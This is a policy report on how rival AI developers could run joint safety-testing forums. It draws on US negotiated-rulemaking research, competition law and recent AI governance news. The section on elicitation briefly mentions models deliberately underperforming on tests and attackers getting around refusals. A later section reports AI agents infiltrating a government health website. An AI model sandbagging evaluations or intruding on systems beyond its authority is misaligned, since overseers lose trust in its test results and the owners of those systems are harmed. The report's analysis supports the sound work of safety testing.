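# Conditions for successful safety-testing forums among competing AI developers

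## What a joint safety-testing forum is

In a joint safety-testing forum, competing AI developers work together on testing their models for dangers, usually delivering the work to a public agency. Developers here are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some forums are permanent, and others disband after a few months. The firms still compete over products, prices and research. They meet only to agree on how to test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, whether it behaves unsafely when it works alone, and whether its safeguards work.

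Besides the developers, a forum usually has a convener and an agency. The convener decides whether to start the forum, selects the parties and runs the meetings. Non-profits can do this. For example, Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* describes an online workshop in October 2024 where that organisation and MLCommons, which builds safety benchmarks, brought together practitioners and policy analysts. The developers supply the models and most of the expertise. They are also subject to the resulting test, so they have a reason to prefer an easy one. The agency is the public body that receives the forum's work. In the forums relevant here, it has retained authority, which means it can accept, change or reject whatever the developers recommend. Its other powers depend on the country's law.

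### The parts of a safety test

A safety test is a structured trial of whether a model has a dangerous capability, whether it behaves unsafely, or whether its safeguards hold. It needs a set of tasks, some access to the model, an effort to draw out what the model can do, a scoring method, and a threshold. Developers can disagree about any of these, and a flaw in any one can make the test misleading.

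Testers choose tasks based on a theory of how harm would happen. If biologists believe that a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most would-be attackers, the test should measure help with laboratory work rather than knowledge of textbook microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from a non-profit that the large developers support, describes three common approaches. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the firm already judged safe enough to release. A more searching approach tests for the ability that experts regard as the bottleneck. The most expensive simulates a long stretch of the attack. Novices attempt a mock version of the laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the help raises the success rate. Anthropic argued in a paper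 of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests may be too short to reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Black-box access lets a tester send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is unrestricted and includes the ability to retrain the model. The researchers also note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests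 but hardly enough to design new ones.

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's abilities, matters because a low score has several possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have refused to answer because its developer trained it to, or it may have underperformed deliberately. An attacker who finds a way around the refusals gets the knowledge anyway. Developers therefore vary the prompts, give the model tools, and keep special versions that rarely refuse. How much of this is enough depends on the resources a realistic attacker would have. New ways to draw out abilities often appear soon after a release, so a result is valid only for a limited time.

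A score of 60 per cent on a set of virology questions is hard to interpret until virologists have answered the same questions. Tests also need to be repeated, because the same model gives different answers on different runs. A threshold then connects the score to a decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), thresholds in developers' published frameworks mark the point at which a firm may pause a model's release or further development until enough safeguards are in place. The score alone does not determine where that point should be, so somebody has to judge how much real danger a given result represents. The Frontier Model Forum counts this judgement among the hardest parts of the exercise.

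### Why rivals would share the work

One reason to join a forum is to save resources. Each developer now builds and runs much of its own testing, and even repeating another party's test takes substantial staff time and computing power, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on competition law, lists less redundant work among the benefits of sharing methods and adds that pooled computing would help smaller firms. For the largest firms, these savings are probably the weakest reason to work with a competitor.

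One reason for developers to test each other's models is that a team that designs a test and runs it on its own model is badly placed to notice what the test left out. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find errors in the original implementation, or find that the model's results shift with small changes of wording that the first team never tried. A rival's staff have built a similar system and have probably met similar failures, so they have some idea of where to look.

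Results from different developers are also hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what three developers disclosed about their chemical and biological testing. All three used the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but omitted human experts' scores, while the reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave the human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the reports fully described the elicitation procedure, so readers cannot tell whether a gap between two models' scores reflects a difference in virology ability or in how much effort each firm put into eliciting it.

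The remaining reason for competitors to cooperate is that one firm's failure can harm them all. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The same day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, considers the two announcements together. The proposal is part of a wider government agenda, and the shared date does not prove that the incident caused it. Still, the incident involved one company's agents, and the proposed duties would also apply to its competitors. This reason is weaker where customers and governments blame only the firm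 that failed, because its rivals may gain from the failure and have less interest in preventing it.

Joint testing also risks exposing a developer's confidential information. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester with grey-box access might work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks. But they are discussing outside evaluators, and the risk is clearly greater when the tester sells a competing model.

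Shared tests can also become less useful over time, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop therefore wanted part of every test set kept private. In a forum, developers help write the tests that their own models later take, so a forum that agrees on common questions needs someone else, most naturally the convener or the agency, to withhold some of them from the developers.

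### What a forum can produce

A common test method is the easiest thing for a forum to produce, because firms can agree on tasks, elicitation, scoring or thresholds without handing over a model or admitting a bad result. Two examples come from the Frontier Model Forum. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) records what the Forum describes as an emerging consensus among firms on a core biosafety threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) does the same for cyber thresholds and how to test for them.

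Sharing results is more demanding for a firm. The developer reports its scores, failed safeguards and near misses to its rivals, the agency or both. An incident report may be useful on its own, but a score is much less useful if the firms have not first agreed how to produce it.

Cross-testing, in which rival developers run safety tests on each other's models, requires the most from participants. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025 on models they had already released. In third-party testing, by contrast, the tester has no model of its own to sell. OpenAI agreed to this kind of testing in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI seems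 very unlikely to give Anthropic the same access.

Members of a forum need to run the same tests in the same way to get comparable results, but finding blind spots requires someone to test differently. If a forum standardises everything, its members may end up sharing one large blind spot. A sensible forum would standardise a core set of tests and also let rivals or outsiders attack a model with methods they choose themselves.

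### Advisory forums and their neighbours

An advisory forum makes recommendations and leaves the decisions to an agency. Several other bodies also bring competitors together to work on safety, and they can look similar from outside because they involve the same firms and often the same people.

A trade association serves its members and lobbies the agency on their behalf. A standards body writes technical specifications that are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large customer requires them. A self-regulator can inspect or punish its own members. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, for instance on prices or output, and a group can be a cartel whatever its name or stated purpose. Felstead explains that if developers contract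 to halt work whenever one of their models fails a test, a court may treat the contract as an unlawful restriction of output, regardless of their motives.

Real bodies mix these types. The Frontier Model Forum has industry backing, as a trade association does, and supports the development of standards. A more contested case is the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by the news site The Information that the firms hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. She had not verified the report independently. The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have, so for now it resembles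 a standards body more than a regulator. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it is also unsettled whether the authority would test models itself, and how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that already does some of it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the dominant American firms of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has a commercial interest in making that accusation, but he also has a point about who gets to write the rules. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit with a similar claim, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

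In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies promised, among other things, to meet regularly on safety standards. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the Accord is voluntary and designates no federal agency to supervise compliance. An advisory forum in the sense used here would need to advise an agency with the authority to say no.

### Four levels of success

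People who call a forum successful may mean success at any of four levels. Participation means the parties meet and stay in the forum. Agreement means they settle on something, such as a method or a threshold. Uptake means the agency uses what they agreed on in a rule, in guidance or in its own testing. Effect means models become safer or people understand the risks better. A forum that finds a danger is worse than anyone thought has had an effect, even if no model has changed yet.

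The levels usually come in this order, though they need not. For example, two developers might find a flaw through cross-testing and fix it within a week, with no agency involved. Evidence is also scarcer for the later levels. Attendance at a meeting is easy to count, but showing that a forum had an effect requires knowing what the developers would have done without it. The declaration that ten AI companies and six governments joined in November 2026 has so far reached only the level of agreement. It includes independent testing and common technical standards, but it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

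An invented case shows how wide the gap can be. A university convenes four developers every month for a year, on behalf of an agency that can require tests before release, and none of them withdraws. They agree unanimously on 200 virology questions and on a rule that a model scoring 80 per cent or more needs extra safeguards. They set no rule on elicitation, because two of the firms would not accept one. One developer then tests the ordinary version of its new model, which refuses 60 questions, answers 122 of the remaining 140 correctly, and scores 61 per cent. A version that never refused, and did equally well on those 60, would have scored 87 per cent. The agency's staff notice the missing rule, decide that they cannot rely on the score, and shelve the document. The developer releases the model on the planned date with the planned safeguards. The university can truthfully report full participation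 and unanimous agreement, but there was no uptake, and the year's work improved neither the model nor anyone's knowledge of the risk.

Five conditions are supposed to make a better outcome likely. Most have their roots in negotiated rulemaking, a US procedure in which affected parties and an agency try to agree on a proposed rule before the agency publishes it. Each answers a different question about a forum:

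- Retained authority: does the agency keep the power to accept, change or reject what the forum recommends?
- Ripeness: do the parties understand the issue well enough, and find it pressing enough, for negotiation to be worth starting?
- Mutual commitment: can each developer count on the others to take part and to carry out what they agree?
- Room to negotiate: is there any outcome that every necessary party prefers to its fallback, that is, to what it expects to get if there is no agreement?
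- Lawful cooperation: can rivals share and agree as much as the work requires without breaking competition law?

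## Where the list of conditions comes from and how well it predicts success

The five conditions come mostly from one law-review article, Philip Harter's *Negotiating Regulations* (1982), which argued for negotiated rulemaking. Harter, a lawyer, wrote it as a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Ordinarily, an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and issues a final rule, which the people it affects can challenge in court. Harter thought this process was slow, costly and needlessly hostile.

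He did not think negotiation would suit every rule. He warned that people do not become reasonable just because a process is called nonadversarial. A party negotiates when it expects to do better that way than by suing, lobbying or waiting. He therefore looked at disputes that had ended in agreement, many of them over mines, dams, power plants and pollution, and drew up nine conditions that make success more likely.

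### Harter's nine conditions

Power has to be balanced, meaning that no party can get what it wants alone. A weak party can still balance a stronger one if it can cause delay. In Harter's example, a mining company expected to win any lawsuit over the environmental impact statement for a uranium mine in Colorado. But a lawsuit would have delayed the mine, so the company negotiated with the environmental groups that could sue.

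The number of parties has to be small, probably below fifteen. Harter admits that this limit isn't exact; it is roughly how many people fit comfortably around a table. The issues have to be mature, which means that the parties have finished using lawsuits and press campaigns to strengthen their positions and have enough information to decide. The political scientist William Zartman's idea of ripeness is related, though it depends on a stalemate that hurts both sides. A decision should also be inevitable, and preferably close, because otherwise anyone who gains from delay can keep talking indefinitely. When the US Department of Energy negotiated with a New England power company that was fighting a ban on burning oil, it kept its formal proceedings running so that the company had a reason to keep negotiating.

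Every party needs a chance to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a paper mill to make expensive changes to its old boilers. The two sides agreed on a new boiler instead, which satisfied the agency and lowered the mill's operating costs. Parties who disagree about basic values are unlikely to find a solution like that, and Harter compares them to people debating which religion is best. Parties also have almost nothing to trade if they are negotiating a single yes-or-no question. Having several issues helps, because a party can give way on one it cares little about in return for another.

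The outcome should not depend on research, because a party that expects bad results from a study would rather attack it than promise in advance to accept it. This condition is awkward for safety testing, where the results ought to decide something. Harter allows exceptions. In a dispute about dredging near wetlands, both sides agreed to abide by unfinished research because each knew it would lose anyway if the findings went against it. Lastly, the parties must expect the agency to use what they agree on, or they will regard the talks as a waste of time.

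Harter claimed less for this list than some of his readers have. He wrote that a negotiation can succeed without meeting all nine conditions, that other factors might matter as much, and that the list was "a reasonable first cut". The number of conditions also varies. A footnote in the same article lists six, and *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), a tribute in the *Administrative Law Review*, also gives the number as six.

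Harter built the list from negotiations that had succeeded, and observed that most of them met the conditions. Testing whether the conditions predict success would also require knowing how many failed negotiations met them. Harter also wrote before any agency had used formal negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) dates the first one to 1983, at the Federal Aviation Administration. The conditions were therefore originally a forecast, based on related kinds of dispute, of what would work in the new procedure.

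One of those neighbouring cases, the National Coal Policy Project of the late 1970s, looks a lot like an advisory forum. Industry and environmental groups agreed on more than 200 recommendations about the use of coal. Several agencies attended, but only as observers, because they wanted to remain free to choose which recommendations to adopt. One of them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, based a proposed rule on a recommendation without saying where it came from. Another, the Office of Surface Mining, opposed the recommendations, saying it had taken no part in developing them. Harter suspected that the office may only have been echoing environmental groups that had refused to join. According to Coglianese, most of the proposals never became law.

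### What Congress made of the conditions

Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996. The Act does not require agencies to negotiate. Its purpose, according to EPA's *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996), is to provide a framework and encourage agencies to use it. An agency must first decide that negotiating is in the public interest, and section 563 lists what the head of the agency must consider. The first item, as worded in OpenJurist's *5 USC 563*, is whether a rule is needed. The list takes some of Harter's conditions quite directly and omits others.

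| Harter's condition | Nearest criterion in section 563 |
|---|---|
| No party can get its way alone | None (the Act asks for balanced representation) |
| Few parties | A limited number of identifiable interests that the rule will significantly affect |
| Mature issues | None |
| A decision is coming anyway | A need for a rule; a likely consensus within a fixed period |
| Every party can gain | Representatives who are willing to negotiate in good faith |
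| No clash of basic values | None |
| Several issues to trade | None |
| Research will not settle the outcome | None |
| The agency will use the result | The agency will base its proposal on the consensus, as far as its legal obligations allow |

The Act adds two practical questions: whether negotiating would unreasonably delay the rule, and whether the agency has the staff and money to negotiate. It caps the committee at 25 members, well above Harter's fifteen, unless the agency finds that it needs more. It also defines consensus as unanimity, unless the members unanimously agree on something less.

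The missing conditions are probably covered by the question of whether a committee is likely to reach consensus in the time available. An official who thinks that the issues are immature, or that the parties disagree about basic values, would have to answer no. But the official must then predict the result, and the Act gives little guidance on how to do so. "Balanced representation" is also much weaker than balanced power, because a committee can have one seat for every interest even though one member could go to Congress and get everything it wants.

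The Act lets an agency hire a convener to help with this prediction. The convener talks to the people a rule would affect and reports on whether a committee is feasible, and anyone may ask to see the report. In practice, the conditions are used mostly at this stage, as a checklist for deciding which negotiations to start. Using them this way makes it hard to find out later whether they predict success.

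### Time and lawsuits

Supporters of the Act mainly promised that negotiated rules would come faster and end up in court less often. Coglianese tested both promises. Agencies have to announce in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, that they intend to negotiate, so he could count the failures as well as the successes. By the end of 1996 federal agencies had announced 67 negotiations. They had issued final rules in 35, abandoned 13 before consensus could develop, and still had 19 pending. The 35 rules made up 0.07 per cent of all final rules issued since 1983.

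Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had earlier found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 11 months less than the agency's substantial rules as a whole. A White House review of government performance then used this figure to promote negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese repeated the comparison with all twelve negotiated rules EPA had completed, and then with three pending ones, treated as if EPA had issued them at the end of 1996. The last row of negotiated rules in the table below is this report's own calculation from his data.

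| Group of EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Four negotiated rules (Kerwin and Furlong) | 778 | 868 |
| All twelve completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same twelve plus three pending | 1,129 | 1,104 |
| The twelve without the two slowest | 781 | 746 |
| Substantial EPA rules in general (Kerwin and Furlong) | 1,108 | 872 |

Even the original data gave the claim only weak support, since the medians in the first and last rows are almost the same. But the new comparison is also fragile, because the saving of nearly eleven months reappears if the two slowest rules are left out. One of them protected farmworkers from pesticides and took nearly seven years after a party walked out. The other dealt with leaks of volatile chemicals, and Harter objected that Congress had delayed it by rewriting the Clean Air Act partway through.

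Coglianese has a good answer to the objection. Outside events delay ordinary rules too, so it would be unfair to exclude delayed cases from only one side of the comparison. He also points out that his method favours negotiation, because it starts counting when the agency announces its intention to negotiate, after months of preparation. By his method the four rules in the first row took 647 days, against 778 by the agency's internal files. Twelve rules seem too few to show that negotiation saves time, or to rule out a modest saving. They do not support the confident claims that officials made to Congress.

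The figures on lawsuits are more damaging. Coglianese checked court dockets and found challenges to about 26 per cent of the rules EPA issued from 1987 to 1991, and to 35 per cent of its significant rules on air pollution and hazardous waste. Companies and other groups had challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules. For years politicians and scholars had repeated that 80 per cent of EPA's rules ended up in court, but Coglianese traced that number to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

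With only twelve rules, the difference between a half and a third could easily be luck. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged in court, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five, so there is little reason to think that negotiation causes lawsuits. But the White House review had put the rate for negotiated rules at 20 per cent. If that were the true rate, six or more would be challenged only about one time in fifty, so the promise that negotiation would nearly abolish litigation looks false.

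Harter disputed which legal challenges should count. He told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact, which excludes every case where the agency changed the text afterwards. Coglianese replied that even this narrower claim was wrong, because outsiders had sued over rules that everyone in the negotiation accepted. In a longer reply in 2000, Harter continued the argument about counting and added that negotiation produces better rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this. Neither side settled whether negotiated rules are better, which is harder to measure than the date of a lawsuit.

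Part of the dispute is about what a negotiation is meant to achieve. If the aim is for participants to stand by the text they approved, then they are no longer bound once the agency changes that text, and Harter's way of counting makes sense. But an agency that wants to stay out of court will care about every lawsuit, regardless of who brings it or why.

The lawsuits from outsiders also show a drawback of the condition that there should be few parties. Fewer parties can reach agreement more easily, but more people are left out who never agreed to the result. EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner gasoline with car makers, oil companies, producers of renewable fuel and environmental groups. A trade association for about 200 tank-truck companies had no direct or indirect representation on the committee, and it sued when the final rule made its members liable if the fuel they carried fell short of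 the standard. Irrigation districts also sued after EPA brokered a deal between a power plant and environmental groups over haze at the Grand Canyon, because the districts bought the plant's electricity.

### What the participants thought

Speed and lawsuits may be the wrong tests of success. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations. Seventy-eight per cent said that the benefits of taking part had exceeded the costs, though people from environmental groups were less satisfied.

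This first phase had no comparison group. In the second phase, the two researchers interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. According to Coglianese, who saw a draft, 85 per cent of the negotiators and 76 per cent of the others said that the benefits at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The article that Langbein and Kerwin published in 2000 was more favourable, reporting that negotiators rated the quality of their rules higher and said they learned more. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, argue that such satisfaction is valuable in itself, because people accept a rule more readily if they helped write it.

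That is plausible, and it may be the strongest argument for the procedure. But the sample leans towards successful negotiations. Seven of the eight succeeded, and only six of the 101 people came from the one that failed. The researchers dropped the farmworker negotiation because they had trouble locating the participants. People who spent months on a committee also have reasons to tell an interviewer that it was worth it.

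### The negotiations nobody sees

A deeper problem with all of this research is that it doesn't show what would have happened in the cases that weren't negotiated. In an invented example, an agency has 40 rules to write. Its convener thinks the issues are mature in ten cases, so the agency negotiates those ten, and eight end in agreement. The agency reports a success rate of 80 per cent and credits the convener's judgement. But nobody knows how many of the other 30 would have ended in agreement if the agency had negotiated them. Perhaps none would have, but if 24 would have, their success rate would also have been 80 per cent, and the convener's judgement would have been no help in predicting success.

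Comparing the eight successes with the two failures cannot show whether maturity matters, because the issues were mature in all ten. Screening can therefore make a condition look more important than it is, because every success has it, or less important, because every failure has it too. The only way to find out how much a condition matters is to look at negotiations that started without it, but good conveners allow few of these.

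Selection can also distort the comparison with ordinary rules. If agencies send their most bitter disputes to negotiation, as supporters may argue, a high rate of lawsuits is no surprise. Coglianese found no sign that EPA's negotiated rules were likely from the outset to need more time. He compared them with other significant rules because EPA does not consider negotiating over trivial ones. His comparison is careful, but officials had decided which rules to negotiate for reasons of their own. As far as the published evaluations show, no agency has assigned suitable rules to the two procedures at random.

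Even among negotiations that begin, failures are recorded less often than successes. Coglianese could find the 13 abandoned negotiations because the law made agencies announce them. Proposals that a convener talked an agency out of before any announcement are missing from his data. The duty to announce covers only committees that an agency sets up under the Act, so a private forum of AI developers could meet a few times and dissolve without public notice. Case studies add another bias, as Coglianese notes that participants wrote some of those on negotiated rulemaking.

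### Evidence from other kinds of collaboration

Looking beyond US rulemaking provides more cases. The political scientists Chris Ansell and Alison Gash reviewed 137 of them in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). They included only formal processes that a public agency had started and in which private parties took a direct part in decisions, rather than just being consulted. The agency could still have the final say, as it does in negotiated rulemaking. A forum that only advises is therefore at the edge of what they studied.

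The model drawn from comparing these cases describes what helps and what hurts collaboration. It begins with three starting conditions: how unequal the parties are in power, resources and knowledge; what incentives they have to take part; and whether they have a history of conflict or cooperation. Incentives depend heavily on the alternatives. A group that can get what it wants from a court or a legislature has little reason to collaborate, unless it thinks it needs the others anyway. A history of conflict need not prevent collaboration, because enemies who depend on each other sometimes have the strongest reasons to talk. Once collaboration begins, much depends on leadership, clear ground rules and the slow building of trust, often through small early successes.

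This is the best support that any of Harter's conditions has. Two of the three starting conditions are close to his points about balanced power and the chance to gain, and they reappeared across many policy areas and places. But Ansell and Gash had to rely on what the original case studies reported. They did not measure success uniformly, and they had no case studies of processes that were never convened. Their model is a well-informed set of hypotheses, but it does not give the odds that a forum with certain features will succeed.

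### How much each condition can bear

None of the researchers tested Harter's nine conditions individually. Coglianese tested the procedure as a whole. The conditions could be right and the procedure still disappointing, for example if agencies applied the conditions badly.

Comparisons across cases support the conditions of balanced power and a real chance to gain, though with the weaknesses just described. Support for the requirement that the agency use the result comes from the coal project, where two agencies treated the same recommendations in opposite ways. The contrast is suggestive, but it comes from a single project.

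The case for setting a deadline rests mainly on practitioners' judgement, and some practitioners warn that deadlines can prevent negotiation. The White House review that praised negotiation also warned Congress that deadlines shorter than two years could rule it out. The Food and Drug Administration decided against negotiating its food-labelling rules because the statute left too little time. A deadline probably helps once talks are under way and hurts if it leaves too little time to organise them. The ideal number of parties is also based on experience, and the tank-truck case shows that keeping the number low has drawbacks.

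The remaining conditions (mature issues, shared values, several issues to trade, research that leaves the outcome open) rest on examples and common sense. Early evaluators worked the same way. A 1986 study in *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* examined the first negotiations one at a time. For the one on pilots' flight hours, it discussed whether the subject was suitable, what incentives the parties had to take part and why the negotiation succeeded. The farmworker rule fits the condition about shared values, since the parties disagreed about values as well as science and one of them left. But such a case is easy to find after the fact, and nobody has counted how many negotiations with a similar clash went well.

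Harter's conditions also fit a forum of competing AI developers less well than they fit rulemaking. His negotiators were mostly opponents, such as a mill and its regulator, and they were writing a rule that would bind everyone by law. A company did not need to trust its competitors to comply, because the agency would make them. This may be why his list does not include mutual commitment as a separate condition. He hardly mentions competition law either, apart from a footnote suggesting that the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers might join talks on a rule that could harm competition. Both issues matter much more when the parties sell rival products and the result may stay voluntary.

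### Why agencies stopped negotiating

Agencies rarely used negotiated rulemaking, even though Congress, the White House and both parties encouraged it. By 2008 Jeffrey Lubbers, a former research director of the Administrative Conference, was writing about the procedure's "unfortunate waning". Lubbers, who supported the procedure, blamed its decline partly on agencies' lack of funds and on the loss of the Conference, which had promoted negotiation until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* mentions that doubts about whether negotiation saves time or prevents lawsuits may also be a reason.

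The work also falls heavily on a few people. EPA found that its managers spent far more time on a negotiated rule than on an ordinary one, and the Department of Agriculture called the process expensive. An agency has to charter an advisory committee, find representatives and hold public meetings, then still publish the draft and answer comments as it would for an ordinary rule. As Harter foresaw, sending someone to months of meetings can cost a small citizens' group more than filing comments. He thought the government might have to pay some of these groups' expenses.

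Agencies also had an easier way to learn what affected people thought. In 1995 members of Congress tried to force the Department of Agriculture to negotiate its new meat safety standards. The Secretary of Agriculture, Dan Glickman, refused and instead offered a series of informal meetings with the affected parties, which Congress accepted. The meetings let the department hear from everyone without having to get them all to agree. Most advisory forums are closer to Glickman's meetings than to the procedure that Harter designed.

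## What it means for the agency to keep the decision

An agency retains authority over a forum's work only if it has a legal power to decide something, such as the content of a rule or whether a company has met its duties, and has not promised that power away.

### What an agency can offer a forum

At a minimum, an agency can listen to outside advice. According to OpenJurist's *20 USC 1098a*, US law on student aid requires the Secretary of Education to obtain advice and recommendations from students, colleges, lenders and loan servicers while the department develops its rules. The Secretary does not have to agree with them. The Advisory Forum under the EU's AI Act seems to be in a similar position. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum elected one co-chair for commercial members and one for non-commercial members, and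 discussed which topics to advise on.

An agency can also promise to consider what the forum produces, which means that it will judge the work and give the participants its verdict, but may still reject the work. The AI Act does this for codes of practice, which set out how developers can meet their legal duties. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and a board of member states must publish their assessment of whether a code is adequate.

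A promise to propose goes further, because the agency commits to publishing the forum's text as its draft rule. The US Department of Education (2008) promised a committee on student loans that, if the committee agreed on everything, the department would use its wording in the proposed regulations. The department could depart from that wording only if it reopened the talks or gave the members a detailed written explanation. In return, the members would not criticise the agreed text during public comment. The department still decided what the final rule would say, after hearing from everyone else.

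Some agencies have no power to make binding decisions. They can run tests, give advice and publish reports, but if a forum gives them an excellent protocol, they can only recommend it, possibly to the same firms that wrote it. In a meeting, such an agency may look just like one that has the power to make rules but is only listening, though the second agency may still write a binding rule the following week.

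### What US law lets an agency promise

US courts will not hold an agency to a promise to adopt whatever an industry agrees on. Posner explained why in his opinion in *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), from the federal appeals court in Chicago. The case concerned servicers, which keep records and collect payments on government-backed student loans. Some had cost the government large sums through mistakes and fraud. In 1992 Congress authorised the Department of Education to regulate them and required it to negotiate over its draft rules first.

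During the talks, an official promised the servicers that the department would abide by any consensus they reached unless it had compelling reasons not to. The servicers agreed that they should not be liable for their mistakes at all, and the department refused. Its own draft had limited a servicer's liability to the fees it earned from its customers. The servicers rejected that offer, and the department then proposed a rule with no limit. They sued, arguing that the department had negotiated in bad faith.

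Posner ruled against them. He reasoned that if courts enforced such a promise, public comments would be irrelevant, because the agency would have committed itself before reading them. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act "simply creates a consultative process" before the formal one. He also rejected the argument about the withdrawn offer, because nobody would dare to make an offer if the other side could reject it and then treat it as a ceiling on later demands.

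Posner also doubted that the official should have made the promise, which sounded to him like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". The ruling did not depend on whether the promise was proper, but his doubt matters for a forum of competitors because the industry in *Riley* had reached its consensus by itself. In an ordinary negotiated rulemaking, the agency sits on the committee and can block a text it dislikes, since consensus normally means unanimity. The agency therefore gives up little by promising to propose the committee's text. If an agency promised to adopt whatever five AI developers agreed among themselves, it would be making the kind of promise that troubled Posner.

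Participants get little legal protection in return. Posner supposed that a court might strike down a rule if the agency had intended from the start to stonewall, but he doubted that the Act provided any remedy. He also refused to let the servicers search negotiators' notes for evidence of bad faith. A developer that relies on an agency's promise therefore depends mostly on the agency's interest in being believed in later negotiations.

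The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also keeps decisions with officials. It covers most groups that a federal agency sets up to get collective advice from outsiders. These committees may only advise, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. Each needs a charter and members whose points of view are fairly balanced. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting and can adjourn it. The agency must announce meetings in advance, hold them in public and make the records available, with exceptions for material such as trade secrets and classified information.

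Developers are unlikely to want to describe a failed safeguard at a public meeting, and closing the meeting requires a legal justification each time. An agency can avoid the Act by asking participants for their individual opinions, but then it gets no agreed protocol. A forum that a university or non-profit sets up and runs independently usually falls outside the Act, because the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in 1989. This makes a private convener attractive, but the public loses its right to observe the meetings.

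### Why a firm would contribute without a vote

An agency that keeps the decision asks a lot of developers, who contribute staff time and expertise to a result it may throw away. The argument that they will contribute anyway depends on the agency acting whether or not the forum agrees. When talks over debt relief for defrauded students ended without consensus in 2018, for example, the Department of Education issued its own proposal (The Regulatory Review, *Negotiated Rulemaking and the Borrower Defense Regulation*, 2018). Brookings describes student-loan talks in which one member, representing for-profit colleges, blocked consensus on several issues but could not block the rule. It thinks the talks may still have improved the proposal.

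The next premise is that the agency knows less than the firms. This is plausible for AI, since developers have the models and know from experience which safeguards tend to fail. The size of the gap depends on the agency's budget and staff.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from these two premises that the agency will probably use good work if somebody offers it. Developers and officials can disagree about what counts as good. The servicers in *Riley* presumably thought that exempting themselves from liability was a good idea. In the coal project of the 1970s, the agency that opposed the recommendations complained that it had taken no part in developing them. An agency is more likely to use a protocol if its officials were present while the forum wrote it and if the protocol serves the agency's purposes as well as the firms'.

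The last premise is that official use matters to a developer. If the agency adopts a test that the developer already runs, the developer doesn't have to pay for a second one or face a badly designed one that makes a safe model look dangerous. If all four premises hold, a developer can gain from taking part even without a vote.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking part costs a developer 2 and that a protocol is worth 10 to it if the agency adopts it. If the chance of adoption is *p*, the developer expects to gain 10*p* − 2, so it joins if it thinks *p* is above 20 per cent.

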